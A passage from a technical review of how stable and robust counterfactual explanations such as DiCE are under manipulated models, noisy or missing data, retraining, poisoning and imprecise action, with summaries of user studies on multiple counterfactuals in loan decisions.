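The idea that small input changes could matter in practice goes back to Slack and colleagues, who showed in 2021 how a dishonest lender might exploit them. The lender trains a model for which the counterfactuals of refused men and women require equally large changes, so an auditor sees nothing wrong. The lender also finds a small perturbation δ that, when added to a man's record, leads the explainer to a counterfactual requiring much smaller changes. In one of their examples, changing a male applicant's age by half a year was enough.

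Slack and colleagues trained such models in two stages. They first searched for a small δ that moves men's records towards approval while keeping the model accurate. They then fixed δ and adjusted the model so that the explainer's search finds a distant counterfactual when it starts from the original record and a nearby one when it starts from the altered record.

They built separate models to exploit DiCE, the 2017 method and two other explainers. For DiCE, they generated four counterfactuals per record and used only the one closest to the person. The table shows the average cost for the favoured group, measured from the person's true record:

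| Dataset | Explainer | Cost without δ | Cost with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 2017 method | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Communities and Crime | DiCE | 42.63 | 9.57 |
| German Credit | 2017 method | 5.08 | 3.16 |
| German Credit | DiCE | 6.81 | 3.38 |

In Communities and Crime, the records are US communities, and the favoured group is those without a Black majority. DiCE's costs fell by a factor of 4.5 on this dataset and by a factor of 2 on German Credit. The changes to the records were small, with δ for DiCE on Communities and Crime averaging under 0.02 standard deviations per feature across the 99 features. The manipulated models were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

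This shows that DiCE can be very unstable on a model designed to make it so, but not how often the problem arises on an ordinary model. It also doesn't point to diversity as the cause, since the 2017 method, which has no diversity term, was far easier to exploit on Communities and Crime. DiCE may have benefited there from having four chances to find a counterfactual that requires only small changes, although it had no advantage on German Credit.

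Starting the search from random points reduced the factor for DiCE from 4.5 to 3.4. For the 2017 method, Slack and colleagues also tried adding noise to the starting point. The factor fell from 20 to 1.2, but the manipulated model's accuracy dropped to 75%. Using fewer features or a smaller network also made the 2017 method harder to exploit, but they didn't report those two tests for DiCE.

### Plausible counterfactuals and fixed targets

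Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied ordinary models and single counterfactuals. They prove a limit on how far the nearest counterfactual can move. If the noise moves the record by at most ε, and the nearest counterfactual was originally at a distance m, then it moves by at most

2ε + 2m

The disc example from the mathematical results almost reaches this bound, which Artelt and colleagues call rather loose. The records in that example were 0.2 apart and the nearest counterfactual was 9.9 away, which gives a limit of 20.2. The counterfactual moved by 20. The limit grows with the distance to the nearest counterfactual, so an error in the record can move the counterfactual furthest for people who are far from approval.

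For a linear model with d features and noise of variance 1 in each, the expected squared distance between the two counterfactuals is exactly d − 1. The nearest point on a flat boundary lies straight across from the person, so noise towards or away from the boundary doesn't move that point, while noise in the other d − 1 directions moves it by the same amount. The expected squared size of the noise is d, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the record does. Artelt and colleagues see the growth in instability as features are added as a "curse of dimensionality", but with a flat boundary it happens because each feature adds noise, not because the noise is amplified.

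Artelt and colleagues then compared nearest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which have to lie where training records with the desired outcome are reasonably dense. Plausible counterfactuals moved less for every combination of three datasets and three types of model. The median distance they moved was shorter by roughly three quarters or more on data about wines, 9% to 14% on handwritten digits, and 4% to 8% on breast cancer data. Plausible counterfactuals also moved less when the researchers set as many as half of the features to zero.

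The noise in these tests was sometimes more than a small error. If it pushed a record across the decision boundary, Artelt and colleagues looked for a counterfactual in the record's original class, which could be quite different from the counterfactual for the original record. Leofante and Potyka excluded such cases.

DiCE has no plausibility term, and these results suggest that adding one could make it more stable without giving up diversity. But Artelt and colleagues didn't test sets of counterfactuals, and restricting counterfactuals to dense regions could also reduce the variety of options.

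Wang and colleagues designed an explainer for both diversity and stability. It uses normal ranges, such as a body mass index (BMI) between 18.5 and 24.9. It treats values outside these ranges as the causes of the unwanted prediction, and can change such a value only to the nearest end of its range. People with BMIs of 40 and 40.3 would both get a target of 24.9, so small errors in a feature that the explainer changes don't affect the advice.

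The explainer looks for minimal groups of abnormal values that would change the prediction if corrected. A group is minimal if the prediction would stay the same when any one of its values is left uncorrected. For one patient, correcting BMI alone might be enough, and so might correcting blood pressure and cholesterol together. Because no minimal group contains another, the options differ in which features they change. Wang and colleagues report that these sets of options were more consistent and more diverse than those of existing methods, on both artificial and real data.

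The explanation can still change abruptly. If correcting BMI is barely enough to change the prediction, a small error in another feature could mean that the patient has to correct blood pressure too. The method also needs meaningful ranges, which exist for many medical tests but not for loan size. Where they are missing, it copies values from a typical record with the desired outcome.

Wang and colleagues add that stability is not always desirable. For example, a researcher studying how climate change affects sea turtles may want the counterfactuals to respond to small differences in temperature.

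### Missing values

Sometimes a value is missing, and the lender fills it in with an estimate (imputation). Jiang and colleagues treat this as a special case of input changes, where the true and completed records differ only in the features that were missing.

Suppose the loan applicant's income is missing and the lender fills in £52,000 instead of the true £50,000. The completed application scores 49.5, three points short of approval. The explainer recommends an income of £55,000, a term six months longer or a loan £1,500 smaller. Either the longer term or the smaller loan would bring the true application to only 50.5, so both fail. An income of £55,000 would be enough, but an applicant who reads the advice as a £3,000 raise would reach only £53,000 and still be rejected.

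This is a failure of survival, as with the clerk's overstated income. Diversity helps the applicant only because one option replaces the missing value with a definite target. If the applicant treats all three options as changes rather than targets, all three fail because the same £2,000 error affects each one.

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values*, prove that if filling in a missing value changes the model's prediction for the person, the lowest-effort change recommended for the completed record either fails on the true record or takes more effort than necessary. They also show that filling in the population average can lead to very different advice. Some models based on decision trees accept records with missing values, so the lender doesn't need to fill them in, but Kanamori and colleagues found that missing values strongly affected the recommended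 changes for these models too.

To deal with this, they look for a change that works for several plausible estimates of the missing value. With income estimates of £48,000, £50,000 and £52,000, the loan applicant would have to plan for the lowest and extend the term by 14 months. This protects against a wrong estimate, but the extension is longer than the ten months needed under the true record.

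In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) compared DiCE with nine other methods on four datasets with 4 to 11 features each. They deleted one, two or three values at random from each of 100 test records and filled them in using three standard techniques. They then applied each recommended change to the original, complete record to see whether it worked.

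Nine of the ten methods always produced a valid counterfactual, and the 2017 method did so 85% of the time. The recommended changes often failed on the true record anyway:

| Values missing | Methods designed for survival after model changes | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 71% |
| Three | 70% | 59% |

These figures are medians across datasets and techniques for filling in values. The methods in the middle column were built to withstand changes in the model, not errors in the record, but the extra margin they leave seems to protect against both. Their counterfactuals require larger changes to the record than those from the method that finds the closest counterfactual exactly. Kanamori and colleagues' method did about as well as the methods in the middle column, although its counterfactuals were the least plausible.

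Filling in the gaps with estimates based on the most similar complete records gave the best results, and using simple averages gave the worst. Leofante and colleagues didn't include DiCE or any other explainer that returns a diverse set, so the protection that the pay rise gives the loan applicant has yet to be tested on real records.

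## Experiments on noisy training data, retraining and inexact action

The harm that errors in the training data do to an applicant depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose the toy lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying, according to its files, is at least 50%, but the files list 10% of defaults as repaid loans. An applicant with a true chance of 44.4% then appears to have a 50% chance. If the true logit of repaying is the score minus 52.5, the approval threshold drops from 52.5 to about 52.28, and the explainer proposes an income of £54,780. When the lender corrects its files and retrains, the threshold returns to 52.5, and an applicant who reached the proposed income is £220 short.

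The opposite error, listing repaid loans as defaults, makes this lender too strict, so correcting it would leave the old advice valid. A curved boundary can move outwards in one place and inwards in another, so correcting either error can then invalidate some advice.

If the errors instead run in both directions and flip 10% of all labels at random, a true probability p becomes 0.1 + 0.8p in the files. A probability of 50% stays at 50%, so the boundary wouldn't move with unlimited data, though it still shifts by chance when data is limited. Every other probability moves towards 50%, which makes the model less confident. DiCE's hinge loss reaches zero only at a probability of 73%, so DiCE would propose an income of about £56,320 to this applicant instead of £56,000, which is harder to reach but leaves a larger margin above the boundary.

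### Eight kinds of model change

*Robust to Which Model Change?* by Kostrzewa and Zięba, from September 2026, is the broadest test of retraining and one of the few to include random label errors. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset). Eight methods each produced one counterfactual per record, for 3,093 requests per method. Kostrzewa and Zięba kept these counterfactuals fixed and checked them against 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each kind of change. For label noise, they flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the training labels and retrained.

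| Change to the model | Test predictions that changed | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random resample of the data (bootstrap) | 4.92% | 0.039 |
| Different network size | 4.69% | 0.038 |
| Different random starting values | 4.57% | 0.036 |
| Flipped labels | 3.69% | 0.045 |
| Different training settings | 3.10% | 0.028 |
| Added data | 2.18% | 0.017 |
| Deleted data | 1.87% | 0.014 |
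| Small random changes to the network's parameters | 0.95% | 0.007 |

Flipped labels ranked fourth for changed predictions but first for the shift in probability. This fits the arithmetic above, in which random flips lower a model's confidence more than they move its decision boundary. However, the models vary enough that the exact order is uncertain.

Changing only the random starting values for training affected more predictions than flipping up to a tenth of the labels. The label-flip tests kept the original starting values to isolate the effect of the labels. A lender that corrects its files and trains a new network from scratch may change both the labels and the starting values, so the label-flip figures probably understate the effect on applicants in practice.

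Two of the eight methods, the 2017 method and a lookup of the nearest approved training record, are not designed to find counterfactuals that survive change, but the other six are. RNCE and APΔS look for counterfactuals that withstand small changes in the network's parameters, ROAR guards against the worst small change to a linear approximation of the model, and RBR allows for shifts in the data. BetaRCE tests candidates on a collection of retrained models, and RobX checks the model's predictions around each candidate. The table shows survival averaged over all eight kinds of change, counting only counterfactuals that were initially valid. Distance is in MADs per feature, as in DiCE's formula.

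| Method | HELOC, survival | HELOC, distance | Diabetes, survival | Diabetes, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 52.1% | 0.435 | 58.6% | 0.447 |
| RBR | 66.8% | 0.487 | 81.7% | 0.538 |
| Nearest training record | 83.1% | 0.858 | 85.9% | 1.201 |
| ROAR | 92.7% | 0.477 | 93.2% | 1.314 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 83.5% | 0.276 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 99.3% | 1.132 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 | 97.9% | 1.336 |
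| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.959 | 100.0% | 1.358 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.367 | 100.0% | 2.316 |

A counterfactual on the boundary should survive about half of all small random shifts, and the 2017 method did little better. RobX had a survival rate of at least 99.4% for every dataset and every kind of change, including flipped labels. The rate was at least 95% for RNCE and above 91% for BetaRCE.

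The stricter RobX setting seems to waste the applicant's effort. On HELOC, it raised the distance by 43%, from 0.959 to 1.367, even though the balanced setting had already reached 100.0% after rounding.

Robustness to one kind of change is a poor predictor of robustness to another. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small parameter changes, which the method is designed to handle, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting values. A survival rate can also be high when a method often fails, because it excludes counterfactuals that were invalid before the change. On wine quality, ROAR produced valid counterfactuals for only 72.8% of requests, and 93.1% of those survived, so 67.8% of requests led to advice that worked after the change.

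Kostrzewa and Zięba didn't test DiCE or measure diversity, and each method gave one counterfactual per person. Their results do suggest that a counterfactual isn't safer just because it lies further from the person. On HELOC, the nearest training records were almost twice as far away as ROAR's counterfactuals but survived less often. Extra distance helps only if it takes the counterfactual deeper into the approved region. DiCE's counterfactuals tend to lie further away than those of methods without a diversity reward, but its DPP score rewards distance in any direction, so the extra distance may not make them safer.

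### How RobX builds in a margin

RobX comes from Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*. It doesn't search for counterfactuals from scratch but repairs those of another explainer. To judge a counterfactual c, it draws 1,000 random points close to c, runs the model on each, and computes

score(c) = mean prediction − standard deviation of the predictions

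Suppose the predictions around one counterfactual average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while half of those around another are 1.0 and half are 0.6. The second set also averages 0.80, but its standard deviation is 0.20. The "counterfactual stability" score of Dutta and colleagues subtracts the standard deviation from the average, so the first counterfactual scores 0.75 and the second 0.60. The score is meant to predict whether a counterfactual will remain valid after the model is retrained.

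The repair has four steps:

1. If the score reaches a chosen threshold τ, return the counterfactual as it is.
2. If not, find the nearest training records that have the desired outcome and pass the same test.
3. Move the counterfactual towards each of these records in small steps, until it passes.
4. Of the results, return the one closest to the person.

One could apply this to every member of a DiCE set, but neither study tried it. Several members might then move towards the same training record, which would reduce diversity.

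Dutta and colleagues also prove a limit on the risk of failure for training records that pass the test. If the new model's prediction for such a record has an expected value above the score and a standard deviation of at most V, then

probability of failure ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²)

With V = 0.1, a threshold of 0.65 limits the risk to 31% and a threshold of 0.8 limits it to 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover the points RobX usually returns, which lie between records, and nobody can check the assumption about the new model in advance.

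Dutta and colleagues ran their experiments on XGBoost, a popular method for building a model from many decision trees. Removing a single record from the German Credit training data and retraining invalidated between 7.5% and 27.2% of ordinary counterfactuals, depending on the explainer. In a harder test, they retrained the model on the other half of the data with slightly different settings. On HELOC, only 18.7% of the counterfactuals from one closest-point explainer remained valid. After repair with RobX, all of them remained valid, but their average distance from the person rose from 0.19 to 1.55. The researchers describe the added distance for such explainers as slight, which is hard to reconcile with an eightfold increase.

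In the same experiments, Dutta and colleagues tried a simpler fix, raising an explainer's target probability from 0.5 to 0.7. On HELOC, survival rose from 29.5% to 92.2%, and the distance rose from 0.21 to 0.59, far less than the 1.52 that RobX needed to reach 100%. However, the results looked less like real records. The gradient version of DiCE already does something similar because its hinge loss aims for 0.73, unless the sparsity step afterwards removes the margin. The figures come from tree models and another explainer, so they can't be used to predict DiCE's survival rate.

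A lender could also record the advice it gives and honour it whatever the new model predicts. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage and could be unfair. Two almost identical applicants might get different decisions because only one of them matches an old counterfactual.

### Asking many models at once

While RobX infers how other models might behave from a single model, CROCE trains the other models and measures how far they agree. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski introduced it in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (April 2026). They first train 40 models on random resamples of the data and average the models' predicted probabilities for each training record. A generative model then learns which records are typical at each level of agreement. To explain a decision, CROCE looks for a nearby record that is typical at an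 agreement level of at least γ, which the user chooses and can change without retraining.

The counterfactuals were tested on 30 new models trained on data the original model had never seen. With neural networks on HELOC, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased survival from 92.9% to 97.7%, but it also increased the total change to the applicant's record by 48%. Most of the benefit came from moderate values of γ, and the highest values mainly made the change larger.

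RobX did much worse in April than in the September benchmark. In its most lenient setting, survival was as low as 39.8%, for a logistic regression model of diabetes. That setting used the lowest threshold, starting from 0.5, that gave every test record a valid counterfactual. The balanced setting in September used the median score among training records with the desired outcome, which was at least 0.74 on every dataset. The September study also used only neural networks, and in April even the lenient setting did better on those. RobX's survival figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the type of model.

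The April experiments also included an explainer designed to produce plausible counterfactuals, but not to keep them valid when the model changes. On HELOC with neural networks, its counterfactuals were closer to real records than RobX's, but 65.4% survived the harder test, compared with 78.6% for lenient RobX. This result suggests that adding a plausibility term to DiCE's formula, which has been criticized for lacking one, wouldn't by itself make its counterfactuals robust to model changes.

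Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, offer a different way to set how much agreement to demand. For each model m, they define the loss of a counterfactual c as 1 − m(c), and they combine the losses into

risk = (1/θ) · log(average of exp(θ · loss))

Suppose nine models give a counterfactual a probability of 0.9 and a tenth gives it 0.2. The average loss is 0.17 and the worst is 0.8. The risk is 0.20 with θ = 1 and 0.57 with θ = 10, and it approaches the worst loss as θ grows. An explainer that accepts risks below 0.3 would therefore keep this counterfactual at θ = 1 and reject it at θ = 10. Requiring a low loss even in the worst case can lead to counterfactuals that are far from the person's original record, and there may be no counterfactual that every model accepts.

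### Corrected data and whole sets

Research on this problem began with real changes in data. *Can I Still Trust You?* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) distinguished changes due to data corrections, the passage of time, and a move to another place. In 2021, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju introduced ROAR, which assumes that an opponent may alter a linear model's weights within fixed limits and looks for the counterfactual that does best against the worst alteration. If the toy lender's threshold could rise by one point and the weight on income could fall by 1%, the applicant would need an income of £56,000/0.99, or about £56,570, to be safe.

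The protection depends on how well the limits match the changes that occur. In *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024), between 88% and 95% of ROAR's counterfactuals remained valid across models trained with some of the data removed. The share fell to 44% on one of the three datasets when the models differed only in their random starting values. As in the September benchmark, randomness in training could affect validity more than a change in the data.

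Both early papers dealt with single counterfactuals. Bui and colleagues used the same three kinds of change in their tests of whole DiCE sets, described earlier. Their correction test is unusual because it used real coding mistakes in the original German Credit data, which a later version fixed. The corrections barely affected the advice, although the models used only four features.

Their most informative result for the dispute about diversity comes from a repair applied to DiCE's sets. For each set, Bui and colleagues picked the three counterfactuals that most limited its chance of surviving as a whole and moved each by at most 0.1, on features scaled from 0 to 1:

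| Change in the data | All five survive, before and after | DPP score, before and after | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different period (business loans) | 80.1%, 94.5% | 0.089, 0.085 | 2.04, 2.01 |
| Different place (students) | 40.8%, 75.7% | 0.136, 0.126 | 1.49, 1.50 |

The repaired sets were nearly as diverse as before and not meaningfully further from the person. So for these linear models, many failures happened because the counterfactuals lacked a small margin in the right direction, not because they were spread out. On the student data, though, about a quarter of the cases still failed.

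Bui and colleagues' own explainer, COPA, had high diversity and survival, but this doesn't show how diversity alone affects survival, because they raised the weights on both together. The extra weight on survival may have offset any harm from the extra diversity. On the corrected credit data, the higher weights also increased the average distance from the person by almost half.

A search of the literature found no study that varies DiCE's diversity weight and the number of counterfactuals separately, retrains the model, and counts how often all the counterfactuals remain valid and how often at least one does. Bui and colleagues kept DiCE at its default weights with five counterfactuals and reported only how often all five remained valid, so their results don't show whether a larger or more varied set leaves a person better protected.

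### Deliberately poisoned data

Random errors are milder than errors introduced to do harm. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) added false records to the training data near the decision boundary, all labelled with the unfavourable outcome. Training on this data moves the model's boundary away from the people it refuses, so they have to change more to get approval.

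Artelt and colleagues tested this on three datasets with three kinds of classifier. With 10% poisoning, the median cost of DiCE's counterfactuals rose in all nine combinations. It also rose in all nine for a lookup of the nearest training record, which has no diversity term. DiCE's increase was larger in six cases, but the false records had been placed using DiCE, which may have made the poisoning more effective against it. Two explainers designed to produce plausible counterfactuals needed more poisoning, 20% for one and 40% for the other, and even at 40% the cost fell in three of the nine cases.

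Standard outlier detectors couldn't reliably find the false records. But the models became less accurate as the poisoning increased, which might alert a lender.

The study measured how large a change new advice required, but didn't check whether old advice still worked. If the decision boundary moves away from an applicant, the required change grows, and earlier counterfactuals that were close to the boundary also tend to end up on the rejected side.

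### Following the advice inexactly

A person's own actions can miss the target even if the model never changes. Suppose the loan applicant aims for a particular income but ends up above or below it by a random amount, with a standard deviation of £500. With a target of £55,000, exactly on the boundary, the application fails half the time. With DiCE's target of £56,000, it fails only 2.3% of the time. The general rule for a linear model and bell-curve errors is

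probability of failure = Φ(−margin / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the score and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In the method from *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2023), the user chooses an acceptable failure rate, and the explainer looks for a nearby counterfactual that meets it. For the loan applicant, a 5% failure rate requires a margin of about £820. A lower rate requires more effort, and users choose their own trade-off instead of all being given the same margin.

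Sparsity affects the size of the margin. Suppose the applicant could also miss the targets for term and loan amount, with standard deviations of one month and £250. Each of the three errors then changes the score with a standard deviation of half a point. For a 5% failure rate, advice that changes one feature needs a margin of 0.82 points, while advice that changes all three needs 1.42 points because the errors add up.

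Counterfactual advice assumes that the features an applicant isn't told to change stay the same. Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, treat these features separately from the ones the applicant is told to change. For example, an applicant who is arranging a longer loan term may meanwhile lose some income, which the advice didn't mention. They found that such setbacks can make a counterfactual much harder to reach than it first seemed, or even impossible. They also found it easier to protect against errors in the features a person is supposed to change than against drift in the others. Sparse advice therefore involves fewer changes that could go wrong, but it relies on more features staying the same.

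The errors in different features may also be related, as when someone who works fewer hours than planned also earns less. In *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026) use a classifier that represents these relationships explicitly, modelling each feature with a bell curve whose centre depends on the outcome and on certain other features. They measure both distance and error on a scale that removes the correlations between features.

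Their search alternates between two steps. The first finds the closest counterfactual that works under every error considered so far, and the second finds the most harmful error within a fixed limit and adds it to those considered. For the toy lender and errors of up to £300, the first proposal would be £55,000. The most harmful error is a £300 shortfall, so the second proposal is £55,300, and the search ends. In Liao and colleagues' experiments on banknote and diabetes data, the faster version of the method also needed about two rounds.

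That version solves the equations directly. It took a fraction of a second on the diabetes data, while a version that used linear approximations took an average of 872 seconds for the most complex network. With 32 features, the linear version was impractical and the direct one sometimes exceeded the one-hour limit. When a search stopped slightly early, the counterfactual still withstood at least 98% of the intended error on average. But the larger of the two error limits tested was only 0.05 standard deviations, or £500 if incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000, and real shortfalls can easily be larger.

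Liao and colleagues return one counterfactual per person and don't compare their method with DiCE. A diverse set could help with inexact action in a way that a single counterfactual can't. An applicant who reaches only £54,700 is 0.3 points short, but if they have also seen the longer-term option, they know that extending the loan raises their score too. One extra month would add half a point and win approval. A test of this would need simulated applicants who can combine the options in a set, whereas survival tests check each counterfactual as issued.

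## Studies of users and reports from applied work

If designers made DiCE's counterfactuals less diverse to make them more robust to noisy data, people would have fewer real alternatives. How much they would lose depends on how they use multiple counterfactuals, which researchers have rarely asked them. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods included users, and only 7% had users compare methods.

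### One counterfactual or twenty-three

For *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) recruited 112 people in Paris who knew little about AI or finance, and analysed the answers of 109. Everyone read about the same fictional applicant, a 26-year-old freelance designer who had been refused a loan to furnish a flat. There were three groups of about 36 people. One group saw a single counterfactual, another saw 23, and the third saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, including filters and a rating of how hard each change would be.

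| | One | 23 | 23 with comparison tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| People who said they were satisfied | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| People who added reasons of their own | 21 | 15 | 11 |
| People who found the explanation complex | 9 | 17 | 17 |

Both groups with 23 counterfactuals understood significantly more than the group with one. The one counterfactual that every group saw contained enough information to answer all seven questions, so the other 22 seem to have helped people understand what a counterfactual is. More people in the group with one relied on their own ideas about lending, such as opening a savings account or finding a stable job.

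The published abstract also reports higher satisfaction. The full results, in Bove's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, show a significant gain only for the group with comparison tools. Even in that group, 19 of 35 people were dissatisfied.

About a fifth of the people who saw 23 counterfactuals combined changes from different counterfactuals into a single plan. One participant thought the best way to get the loan was to reduce the amount, find a new job and wait ten years, but these were three separate options. With the toy lender, combining options is safe because every improvement adds to the score, although making all three changes in full would gain 15 points when five are enough. Bove's model was a random forest, in which two changes that each win approval alone may lead to rejection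 when combined.

Bove calls the counterfactuals "plural" instead of "diverse" because the experiment varied how many there were, not how much they differed. The settings included a diversity weight of 1, but the model was a random forest, so the set must have come from one of the generators that ignore this weight in the current library.

### When more options stop helping

Tompkins, Singh and Miller, in *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, varied both the number of counterfactuals and their diversity. They analysed answers from 208 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The model was a logistic regression that predicted credit risk from the 23 features of the HELOC dataset. Each person studied eight applicants, with the model's decision and up to eight counterfactuals for each. They then predicted the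 model's decisions for eight new applicants and picked the features most likely to change each decision.

The counterfactuals came from Russell's method, not DiCE. Tompkins and colleagues measured diversity as the share of changed features that only one counterfactual in the set changes. The loan applicant's three options score 1 on this measure, while three pay rises of different sizes score 0. They classed sets above 0.8 as high in diversity and sets at or below 0.67 as low.

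| Counterfactuals per applicant | Diversity | Correct predictions, out of 8 | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.64 | 2.39 |
| 1 | – | 5.60 | 3.74 |
| 2 | High | 6.00 | 3.61 |
| 2 | Low | 6.30 | 4.21 |
| 4 | High | 5.62 | 3.36 |
| 4 | Low | 5.64 | 2.81 |
| 8 | High | 5.46 | 2.37 |
| 8 | Low | 5.55 | 2.34 |

The feature score is the average weight of the features a person picked, added up over the eight applicants. People who saw two counterfactuals scored significantly higher than those who saw none, four or eight, but not significantly higher than those who saw one. People who saw eight scored no higher than those who saw none. The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions.

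Of the people who saw eight counterfactuals, 61% wanted fewer and 11% wanted more. Of those who saw two, 25% wanted fewer and 30% wanted more. Mothilal and colleagues suggested that two might be enough, based on a classifier standing in for a user.

The feature score may make long sets of counterfactuals look more harmful than they are. Russell's method returns the closest counterfactual first, so later ones tend to rely on features with less influence. The score is an average, so someone who correctly adds a minor feature to their list scores lower than someone who picks only the most important one.

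Diversity had no significant effect on predictions, feature scores or trust. Averaged over the three set sizes, the feature score was 3.1 with high diversity and 3.2 with low diversity. However, the contrast between the conditions was limited, because up to two-thirds of the changed features in a "low" set could still belong to only one counterfactual, and Russell's method never repeats a change. People therefore probably saw few of the near-duplicates that DiCE's diversity reward is meant to prevent.

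The two studies' results for long sets differ at least partly because participants did different tasks. Bove's participants had the counterfactuals on screen while they answered questions about them. In the other study, people in the largest condition worked through 64 counterfactuals and then had to apply what they had learned to people they hadn't seen before. A refused applicant's situation is closer to that of Bove's participants. Tompkins and colleagues also note that variety may help people act even if it doesn't improve their understanding, since every option in a small or uniform set might be infeasible.

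### What people would agree to do

Choudhury and colleagues asked 20 people to choose between two ways of getting a refused loan approved, in 20 scenarios. People chose the closer counterfactual 64% of the time. This figure doesn't generalize easily, because the researchers used only pairs in which they estimated that the closer counterfactual required changing features that were harder to change.

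The participants disagreed with those estimates and with each other. One ranked credit score as the second easiest of five features to change, and another ranked it as the hardest. People also rejected options that required too large a change in any one feature. After a second study, with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues built a model that combines each person's limits on such changes with that person's weights for each feature. The model predicted people's preferred counterfactuals with 84% accuracy.

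These findings support Laugel and colleagues' argument that designers don't know what a person needs. If each option independently has an even chance of being acceptable, three options give an 87.5% chance that at least one is acceptable, and eight give 99.6%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Near-duplicates add almost nothing, because a person who rejects one will reject the rest. A lender that asked applicants about their limits first could offer fewer options without losing much.

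Other user studies do not isolate the benefit of variety. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals one at a time, so the results can't show what a second option adds. Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden found in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* that people considered five counterfactuals from an explainer called CARE more practical than one from the 2017 method. But CARE also keeps its counterfactuals close to real data and was set to leave race and gender unchanged, and participants always rated the CARE explanations first.

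Giving a range of values can offer users more choice without a longer list of counterfactuals. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, gave 252 people explanations of loan decisions with either exact targets or ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. People who saw ranges answered more questions correctly, felt that they understood more, and were more confident. Understanding did not differ significantly between explanations that used numbers, sentences or pictures.

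Every point in these ranges was valid, so a range also shows an applicant how much room for error they have. Ranges don't replace diversity, though, because a range of incomes doesn't help someone who can't get a pay rise.

Other ways of making counterfactuals more robust to noise may also have drawbacks for users. When Artelt and colleagues added noise to records, plausible counterfactuals changed less than the closest ones. But VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

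### Changing advice and the justification of decisions

None of these experiments gave the same person different advice on different days or let similar applicants compare their advice. Leofante and Potyka warn that unstable explanations can confuse users, but they tested explainers without human participants.

Users might not notice some of the instability. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* treats a change as perceptible only if it alters the words a person would use to describe the value. If an applicant thinks of £55,000 and £55,100 as the same salary, moving the target from one to the other increases the set distance but leaves the advice the same in practice. The applicant would notice if the advice changed from getting a pay rise to taking a longer loan.

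Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that instability matters even if nobody notices it. People who have been refused something tend to take an explanation as a justification, and they expect a justification to be based on real patterns in the world, such as a link between past and future repayment. If a small measurement error changes the explanation, or an equally accurate model would have given a different one, they have little reason to think it reflects such a pattern. Hancox-Li's main test of robustness is whether several partly independent methods give the same explanation, which differs from both stability and survival.

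One of Hancox-Li's examples comes from work by Dong and Rudin on predicting reoffending. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, race was more important in those where criminal history was less important. An organization could therefore choose whichever model had the most acceptable explanation, which Hancox-Li calls a moral hazard. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people found explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable than ones that included them, although all the explanations matched the same model's predictions about equally well.

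Hancox-Li acknowledges that the argument has limits. An explanation that only describes the model may be enough to check that its mathematics works as expected, and experienced data scientists know that other models were possible.

The objection also applies only partly to counterfactuals, because several can be true at once. Either an income of £55,000 or a term of 45 months would have won approval for the loan applicant. The case that Laugel and colleagues make for offering several counterfactuals can serve as a reply to Hancox-Li. Hancox-Li also reports Rudin's opposing view that having many good models is an advantage, because an expert can add sensible constraints without losing accuracy.

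Showing several counterfactuals addresses one of Hancox-Li's complaints, that someone who receives a single explanation doesn't learn that a hundred others would have worked equally well. But it doesn't meet the demand that explanations capture real patterns, since every counterfactual in a DiCE set comes from the same model and could reflect the same mistake. It also doesn't settle who decides which true counterfactuals to show, so a lender could still treat similar applicants unfairly while giving each a true explanation.

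### DiCE in applied work

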